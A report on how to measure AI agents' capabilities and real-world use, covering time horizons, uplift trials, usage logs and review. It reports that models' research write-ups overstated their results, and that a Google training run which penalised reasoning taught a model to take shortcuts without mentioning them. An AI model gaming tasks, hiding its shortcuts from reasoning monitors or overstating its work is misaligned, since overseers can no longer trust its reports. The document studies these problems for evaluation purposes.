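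METR did similar checks in March. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50 per cent horizon by 10 to 15 per cent. It also suggested that METR's 80 per cent horizons might be about 20 per cent too low, though the correction could plausibly be anything from zero to a 50 per cent increase. These changes are small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

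The choice of tasks can affect the estimate even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used machine-learning tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, with an interval of 22 to 62 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, four times METR's January figure. The doubling time was 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's. A rule for agents with horizons above 24 hours would therefore cover Claude Opus 4.6 on the WeirdML tasks but not on METR's, so the rule-maker would have to specify which tasks to use. Errors in the horizon have less effect on forecasts. At the November growth rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the predicted date for reaching a given level by about four months.

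### How long a suite of tasks lasts

A suite stays useful as long as its hardest tasks are beyond the best agents. If the hardest task takes a person M hours, the current horizon is h hours, and the horizon doubles every D months, the horizon will reach the hardest task after D × log₂(M/h) months. A suite whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as the current horizon stays useful for three doublings. That is 21 months at the 2025 paper's doubling time of seven months, and about 11 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

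The table applies this to a 40-hour horizon. It assumes that three experts time each task and that the whole suite takes six months to build.

| Hardest task | Expert hours to time it | Life at a 7-month doubling | Life at a 3.6-month doubling | Life left after six months of building, at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (2 × horizon) | 240 | 7 months | 3.6 months | none |
| 320 hours (8 × horizon) | 960 | 21 months | 10.8 months | 4.8 months |
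| 640 hours (16 × horizon) | 1,920 | 28 months | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |

Even these lifetimes are overestimates, because evaluators need some tasks that the agent usually fails in order to fit the curve well. If they want tasks at least twice as long as the horizon, each suite goes out of date one doubling time sooner, and the suite of 320-hour tasks would last little more than a month after its release.

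At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, timing one 320-hour task costs $96,000, and timing 30 of them costs almost $2.9 million, not counting failed attempts. Each further doubling of task length doubles the cost and adds only 3.6 months before the horizon reaches the tasks. Even with enough money, a task 32 times the current horizon would take one person 32 working weeks, or more than seven months, and the horizon would double twice in that time. The week or two that METR needs to run an agent is a minor delay by comparison.

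METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already identified the need for longer tasks, because most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less. The arithmetic suggests that an evaluator should start on the next suite as soon as it releases the current one, and design it for the time horizon it expects agents to have when that next suite is released. If a body funds test suites through ordinary annual grants, each suite could easily be obsolete before the next grant begins.

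Evaluators could also use finished projects, as Sun and colleagues did for Agents' Last Exam, to avoid paying people to repeat the work. If the practitioners who supplied the projects had kept timesheets, these would show how long the work took. But those times would come from people who already knew the work, unlike METR's newcomers, and any public project may be in the models' training data.

METR has begun to rely on other evidence for new models. In September 2026 it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. It based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. It then had much more access when it studied the speed of research inside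 the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Such judgements can keep up with new models, but outsiders will find them harder to check than a published set of runs.

### Criticisms of the metric

The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task gets steadily harder for an AI as the logarithm of human time rises. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes but rises roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

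METR's best estimates passed through that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably took less improvement than the graph suggests. This fits Lewis's argument that doubling the horizon does not represent a fixed amount of extra capability. METR had considered letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes humans, and in March it thought this was relatively unlikely to move its results outside their existing intervals. Both views could be right, since the intervals are wide. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon, which would let readers see where the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI does not hold.

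Another criticism is that the suite has too few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and this pulled the whole curve down. The suite had only six samples in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests.

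The larger suite of January 2026 partly answers this objection, because each task now has less influence. METR also concluded from the exercise that it needed to define more clearly which tasks it wants to measure performance on. But the same weakness now affects longer tasks. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, much as there were previously only six samples between two and four hours. The full suite is also less varied than its size suggests, because its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, and an agent that can do one task in a family can probably do others.

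The most consequential dispute is over how well benchmark horizons match real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that the best models had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). When Naam compared the same models in the benchmark and company data, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

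Naam, not METR, produced the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style horizons, which adds another source of error. Naam also addresses, in an addendum, the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose nobody can complete a fifth of the requests at a company, perhaps because the data do not exist. An agent that did everything else perfectly would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and its 80 per cent horizon would be close to zero if the impossible requests included short ones. A 50 per cent horizon would be much less affected.

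These objections could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when people assess the whole piece of work instead of letting a program score it. METR and its critics therefore agree that the horizon overstates what agents can do in a normal job. They disagree more about whether its growth rate carries over to real work. If real work is harder by a constant factor, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case no fixed delay would be enough.

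### Open-ended work graded by experts

Developers have trained models hardest on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works well. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so evaluators need experts to grade such work.

In the November update, METR had models design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are consistent only if the bar was somewhat lower than what METR's staff would use in practice. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

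Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method. A test of this type can therefore stop being valid as soon as developers train on the published answer, a possibility that the doubling arithmetic leaves out.

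Unpublished research avoids that problem for a while. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Those authors knew the questions better than any outside grader could, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two questions are also too few to give a success rate.

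Results were similar for ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

All four studies found that agents fell short of experts on work that needs judgement, though the studies used quite different graders and tasks. None gives a trend comparable to the time horizon. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is that graders may become stricter as they get used to better work, or more lenient as they tire. An evaluator could check for this by mixing last year's designs, unlabelled, with this year's. If the old designs get lower marks than before, the graders have become stricter, and the evaluator can adjust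 the new marks.

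## Experiments and surveys with people who use agents

Benchmarks and timed tasks test agents on their own, so governments also need studies of what happens when people use them. An agent that passes a bookkeeping test may still slow a bookkeeper down, because someone has to explain each job to it and check the result. A model that can't finish a dangerous project alone may help a person who can do the remaining steps. A rule that a clerk must approve every large payment won't stop the bad ones that the clerk misses.

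### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without AI. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an agent helps its staff settle disputed card payments. It picks 20 past disputes with known right answers and divides 200 staff at random into two groups. One group works with the agent, and the control group works with the bank's existing software. Graders then mark the decisions without knowing which group made them. If staff with the agent get 14 right on average and the control group gets 12, the uplift is two disputes in 20. The bank also calculates a confidence interval to see how much of the difference could be due to chance.

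The bank has to assign the agent to staff at random. If staff chose for themselves, the quickest learners might pick it, and the bank would attribute the results of their skill to the agent.

The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. Some studies limited the control group to internet search or tools without AI, while others provided human experts or other software. An agent that leads to two more correct decisions than the bank's old software might lead to no more than a free chatbot.

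The 16 studies that the researchers discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A study that size can reliably detect only large effects. With 55 people in each group and a 20 per cent success rate in the control group, the AI group's rate would have to reach about 44 per cent for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would take about 290 people per group. This matters most for misuse, which seven of the studies examined. If a small study finds no significant uplift in a dangerous skill, a regulator should check how large an effect the confidence interval still allows.

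Several things can bias the result even in a large study. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which is far easier than getting an experimental drug in a medical trial. If AI raises the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent and 30 per cent of the control group use it anyway, the control group's success rate will be 26 per cent and the measured uplift will be 14 points instead of 20. Participants also know whether they have an AI, so their expectations can affect how they work. The result also depends on how skilled they are with AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but do much better after six months of practice.

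The model can change during a study. A researcher planning a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name was the same. If such a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison is still fair, but the product changes partway through the study. If it reaches only some participants, they no longer all receive the same treatment.

### METR's trial with software developers

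In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill could not easily distort the comparison.

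METR (2026) reports that, across the 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

METR (2025) worried that people would read the slowdown as proof that AI tools were generally useless. Its research had recently shown that agents could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The findings are compatible, partly because METR's human times came from people new to each task, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects well and had less to gain from help. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so the 19 per cent slowdown is out of date.

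METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
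| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The direction of the effect had reversed, though both later intervals include zero. METR considers these figures an unreliable measure of AI's effect on developers, mainly because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join a study in which they couldn't use AI for half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

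For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and that AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two. AI saves 45 per cent of the total time, but if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10 per cent. METR's random assignment could not correct for withheld tasks, although it worked as intended on the tasks that developers submitted.

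The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse, since it compensated developers less for a tedious day. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Using several agents at once caused a different problem with measuring time. Suppose two tasks would take an hour each without AI, and a developer with two agents finishes both in 70 minutes. If the developer records 70 minutes for each, AI appears to have increased the time spent by 17 per cent, when it actually cut the total by 42 per cent.

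METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. In its progress report for the same winter, METR made the stronger claim that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious conclusion fits the intervals better. METR's reasons for expecting a larger true effect, such as the missing tasks, are persuasive about its direction but give little indication of its size.

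METR proposed several other designs, most of which have drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments would make people more willing to comply but would cover less of their ordinary work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but would deter even more people and make effects harder to detect. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent withholding, but would be less realistic than letting developers choose their own.

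METR tried the last of these in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

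Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot removed the main reason for refusing to take part. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work agents do best, so the speed-up may be smaller for research that needs more judgement. Repeating the experiment with each new model would produce a series of results, although the task will stop being useful once participants get close to the fastest possible program.

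### Draft US guidance and the choices it faces

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI, the AI testing and standards centre within NIST, released an initial draft of guidance on uplift studies. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027, so the recommendations may change. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had already proposed solutions to many of the problems such guidance needs to address, though none is complete.

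| Problem | Proposed remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Studies use different control groups | Agree on standard control conditions for common settings | The standard will age as ordinary software gains AI features |
| Controls use AI secretly | Block websites, lend restricted laptops, or let people own up afterwards without penalty | Close supervision makes the work less like a normal job |
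| The model changes during the study | Have the developer guarantee a fixed version | Customers may no longer be using that version when results appear |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measure skill beforehand and balance the groups, or train everyone | Users will keep getting better after the study ends |
| Every study invents its own tasks | Build a shared library of tasks | Published tasks can end up in training data |

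Other problems have no obvious remedy. Researchers running misuse studies can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be quite different. They can also test only one or a few routes to the harmful goal, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on another.

Paskov and colleagues also describe a mismatch between what studies estimate and what decision-makers want to know. A study estimates how well people use a model today, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after several years of practice, when they may also have better tools. The difference is especially important if the developer plans to release the model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back. Researchers could better estimate future use by including people who are already expert AI users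 and reporting their results separately.

Better reporting would be easier to achieve. One researcher complained that developers' published summaries often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Guidance could recommend reporting the time allowed, the control group's tools, the exact model version and how the researchers found participants. The tasks themselves may have to stay secret, but these details wouldn't normally give an attacker useful instructions.

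### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people who would refuse to join an experiment, including the heavy users whom METR's second trial missed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their work with AI. METR asked about their experience with programming and with agents, their spending on AI tools, and how much money they would want for giving those tools up.

The survey also tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. Speed is how much less time a task takes, while value is broader and covers whatever the worker, their team or its leaders would find worthwhile. Suppose an agent lets a programmer build a chart of office coffee consumption in one hour instead of ten. The task went ten times faster, but if nobody would have spent ten hours on it, the employer has not gained nine hours of useful work. This distinction matters for any survey that asks only about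 time saved, because several developers in METR's second trial said they chose different tasks when they had agents.

Both measures rely on people's guesses about how the work would have gone without AI. The 2025 trial provides the best evidence that such guesses can be wrong, because it compared them with recorded times. Developers thought tasks took 80 per cent as long with AI as without, but the true figure was 119 per cent. An error of the same size would make a tool with no effect appear to make work almost 1.5 times as fast. Dividing every survey answer by 1.5 would not be a reliable correction, because the error came from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and people may have become better judges with practice.

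Asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI avoids estimating time, but their answers reflect more than productivity. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. A person might pay a lot to avoid that walk even if traffic made the car no faster. The answers are also hypothetical, and METR's question about actual spending is only a partial check because many people's employers pay for their tools.

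Surveys are most useful for detecting change. If METR asked the same people the same questions every six months, a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect each round equally, so a rise in the answers would still be evidence of a real increase. A small experiment alongside each round could show whether the exaggeration was constant.

### Simulated users

Replacing participants with language models would make human studies much quicker. A shop could test its refund agent on thousands of simulated customers overnight; τ-bench does this on a smaller scale. Tabassi and colleagues consider such simulations poor proxies for people. How useful the simulations are depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

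A simulation used to compare agents needs to rank them correctly, even if it does not copy people perfectly. Suppose agent A resolves 80 per cent of simulated cases and 70 per cent of real ones, while agent B resolves 78 and 75 per cent. The simulation overstates both scores, but the more serious fault is that it ranks A above B. A developer should therefore use several agents when checking a simulation against real customers, because a test with one agent would show the overstatement but not the wrong ranking.

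The checks should also look separately at customers who are angry, confused or writing in a second language. A simulated customer who always remembers the order number could make a poor agent look good.

Simulation is much less suitable for measuring uplift. A language model playing a novice may already know what the novice is supposed not to know. It also doesn't get bored after 40 approval requests or lose patience with the agent halfway through, and these reactions are among the things an uplift study is meant to measure. Researchers can still use simulated participants to find unclear instructions or broken software before paying human participants.

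### Whether reviewers catch an agent's errors

Many proposed rules rely on a person checking what an agent does, but reviewers may stop looking closely if the agent is nearly always right.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used software project records to follow 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which could suggest complacency, but reviews by 228 developers in projects with no agent activity changed in the same way. Awan therefore attributed the change to wider trends in software development. The developers with agents also tested their code slightly more and wrote 77 per cent longer descriptions of their changes.

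This comparison is good evidence that the agents in those projects did not cause the whole decline. It is weaker evidence that AI played no part, because some developers in the comparison group may have used AI privately.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more requests for revision after companies adopted coding agents. Programmers produced code faster, but the companies' output did not rise by as much because human review had become a bottleneck. An uplift study that timed only the writing of code would therefore overestimate the benefit to the company.

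Reviewers in these companies seem to have worked harder on average, but neither study shows how many errors they missed. More comments might mean that reviewers were more careful or that agents' code had more faults. A quick review might mean that the reviewer was careless or that the code was cleaner.

Researchers could estimate how many of an agent's errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Suppose a bank's agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments a month. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of them, 30 bad payments still go out. Researchers would also have to count the good payments that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

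Ten planted errors would be too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer caught seven, the 95 per cent interval for that rate would run from about 35 to 93 per cent, so between seven and 65 of the 100 monthly errors might get through. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take about 320 planted errors, or 32,000 reviews at the agent's natural rate of one error in 100. Researchers could save time by planting errors more often, but reviewers who find a mistake every few minutes may stay more alert than they would on the job. A sensible compromise would be to compare screen designs or workloads at a high error rate, then test the chosen arrangement at close to the natural rate.

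The bank could also randomly assign reviewers to see either 40 or 100 requests an hour. If the catch rate fell from 80 to 50 per cent at the faster pace, a regulator would have a reason to limit reviewers' workload as well as require human review.

### How quickly the results go out of date

METR's second trial began in August 2025, and METR published the results six months later. By then it had measured the time horizons of five models released after the trial began, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents' time horizons would roughly triple in six months.

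The fixed-task pilot was simpler, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by the time METR published its results for Fable 5. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but repeating the experiment requires new participants, because people who have already done the task would have an advantage.

Saved records can partly make up for this. A 2025 experiment found that language models did not improve novices' performance in a biology laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the original result offers little reassurance about current models, although better advice alone may not be enough for a novice who lacks practical skill. Researchers could plan for such updates by getting participants'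 permission to reuse their conversations and having experts write down the correct advice in advance.

Companies could also build experiments into their rollout of agents. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If a bank with 60 branches can equip ten a month, it can choose the order at random and use the branches still waiting as the control group. The first comparison would be ready after a month, and staff who dislike working without AI would have to do so only until their branch was equipped.

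## Observation of agents in ordinary use

Researchers need records of ordinary use to find out what people in general do with agents, since an experiment at one bank shows only what an agent changes there. These records exist only after an agent is released. They can show which tasks people delegate, how much freedom they give the agent, how often they step in, and how these patterns change over time.

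### Which tasks people delegate

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The main results come from the 86 survey respondents who had a system in production or in a pilot. Their agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. More than 90 per cent served people directly, and about half served the company's own employees. One interviewed team's agent prepared clinicians' requests for insurance approval.

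Sixty-eight per cent of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. In the survey, 74 per cent of respondents relied on people to check the agent's output, but only 31 answered that question, so the figure represents 23 systems.

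AI companies' own logs cover far more people. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had more than five million weekly users by June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to sort Codex requests, so no researcher had to read users' messages. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days, fewer than 1 per cent of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with business accounts and close to 100 per cent of OpenAI's staff. Most requests concerned software, including writing, understanding and checking code.

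A classifier also estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled personal users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026. Some of that rise may come from people sending more requests. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who sends two a month has a 2 per cent chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26 per cent chance. The figures also include requests whether or not Codex completed them.

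A few heavy users can account for most of the usage in such data. The average engineer with a business account got 26.8 per cent of their output tokens (the units of text a model produces) from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. Yet Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all the tokens these engineers received. A regulator who wants to know how many engineers a rule would affect should count people instead of tokens.

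### Freedom and intervention

Users can still make many of the decisions in a task they delegate to an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

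Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. The company therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The explanation fits the data, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Researchers would need an independent count of the agent's mistakes to find that out.

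Interruptions are a small share of users' interventions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, and in another 45.7 per cent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A company that counted only interruptions would miss about 91 per cent of these interventions.

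Only 59 per cent of the code that agents produced ended up in the version users saved to their projects. The share was 65 per cent when the agent wrote almost all the code. Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether this code was better or users checked it less carefully.

Anthropic can see less of what agents do when other companies build them on its models. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from these agents and had Claude classify each one. Claude judged that 73 per cent involved a person in some way and that 0.8 per cent (about 8,000) were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

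Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns, which last about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic says these figures are not directly comparable, and an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would be consistent with both. Its better evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. This suggests that users were trusting the agent more or attempting larger jobs, though the product was also improving over those months.

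### How use and behaviour drift

A trend in usage data may reflect a change in who the users are. Suppose newcomers use automatic approval in 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in 40 per cent. If newcomers' share of sessions rises from half to four-fifths, the overall rate falls from 30 to 24 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suspects this is one reason the longest turns then became somewhat shorter.

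Following the same people avoids this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company for 28 months. Few of them used AI at the start. The company then told its staff to adopt it, and by the end AI tools were writing most of the developers' code.

An agent's behaviour can change over time. Pan and colleagues found that installing a newer model could break a working agent, because its instructions and tests had been tuned to the old model's behaviour. One team ran the old and new models side by side for this reason. An unchanged agent can also perform worse when its surroundings change. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues cite a study of financial agents whose performance deteriorated within months of deployment.

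A shop could check whether its agent or its workload has changed by saving 200 refund requests and running them through the agent every month in a copy of its database. If the results hold steady while complaints rise, the customers or products have probably changed. Researchers can use public logs in a similar way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from 100 real coding sessions and tests what an agent does next.

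### What one log entry should hold

In the refund example, the most important action is the tool call that starts the return of Mei Davis's water bottle. A useful log entry for it, with some invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refund agent, run 48213, with model and scaffold versions; acting for Davis | Which system acted, and for whom? |
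| Authority | Returns policy, version 12; refunds up to $100 without a clerk | What permitted the action? |
| Input | Davis's request and the order record, as the agent received them | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool call | Return function, with the order number, item number and card | What exactly did the agent do? |
| Result | Status changed to "return requested"; $54.04 to refund | What happened? |
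| Approval | Davis agreed at 14:02; no clerk required | Who agreed, and when? |

If the refund broke the shop's policy, the authority field would show whether the agent had been working from an outdated version. If Davis denied agreeing to the refund, an investigator could use the approval field to find the right message. The run number connects the entry to the rest of the conversation. Anthropic has no reliable way to make this connection for other companies' agents, so it has to study their tool calls one at a time.

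*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Ten gave users detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a limit.

Websites may also be unable to tell which agent is visiting them. Six of the 30 agents identified themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

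Checking log entries by hand is slow, and NIST is researching ways to automate it. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a webinar announcement, describes early work on "probes", tools that trace an agent's decisions and check whether they were appropriate. The probes adapt existing methods in which one model judges another's output, and give the judging model a knowledge base to check against. For a refund agent, the knowledge base could contain the returns policy, and the probe would check whether the policy allowed Davis to return the bottle.

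In March 2026 NIST was still asking for practical problems on which to develop the probes. A probe can't make up for a missing log entry. Before relying on a probe, a shop would also need to know how many bad refunds it fails to detect.

### Detail against privacy, storage and reviewers' time

The SWE-chat collection contains 11.6 million logged events, or roughly 640 per session. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each event would need almost an hour per session. Storing text is much less of a problem, since 10,000 such sessions would take up about 13 gigabytes at two kilobytes per event. Adding a half-megabyte screenshot to every event would raise this to more than three terabytes.

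Companies therefore have to choose what people read. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. They sent the low-confidence answers to experts, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is important because the model may give a wrong answer a high rating.

Detailed logs also contain information that customers would want kept private. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Removing names only partly solves the problem. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which builds tests from SWE-chat, replaced personal identifiers such as email addresses with pseudonyms before release, even though the source data were already public and redacted.

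Publishing only totals gives stronger protection, but it hides rare cases. Anthropic leaves out any group of similar actions that has too few tool calls or customers. If only two customers used an agent for something dangerous, that use would not appear in the published results. A regulator looking for such uses would have to search for them separately.

### Whether written reasoning can serve as a record

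Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can mislead readers about why an agent did something. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows why. The run included a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, and Google accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

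Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

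Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought shortcuts were becoming much rarer. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed 11.2% of shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end.

This was one small run that Google did not use for any production model, so the percentages may not apply to agents on sale. But a shop that rents a model usually can't tell whether its developer made a similar mistake. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and customers could ask other developers whether they do the same.

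The reasoning is still worth keeping because it revealed almost two-thirds of the shortcuts even at the end of the run. An investigator can use it to find misconduct, but reasoning that shows no misconduct does not prove that there was none. The tool call and its result are better evidence for Davis's refund because ordinary software records them.

### Laboratory and field results for the same tool

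GitHub Copilot is one of the few tools tested in both laboratory and field experiments. Its early versions suggested code as people typed, so they were not agents, but the experiments show how much results can change outside a laboratory. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time than those without it.

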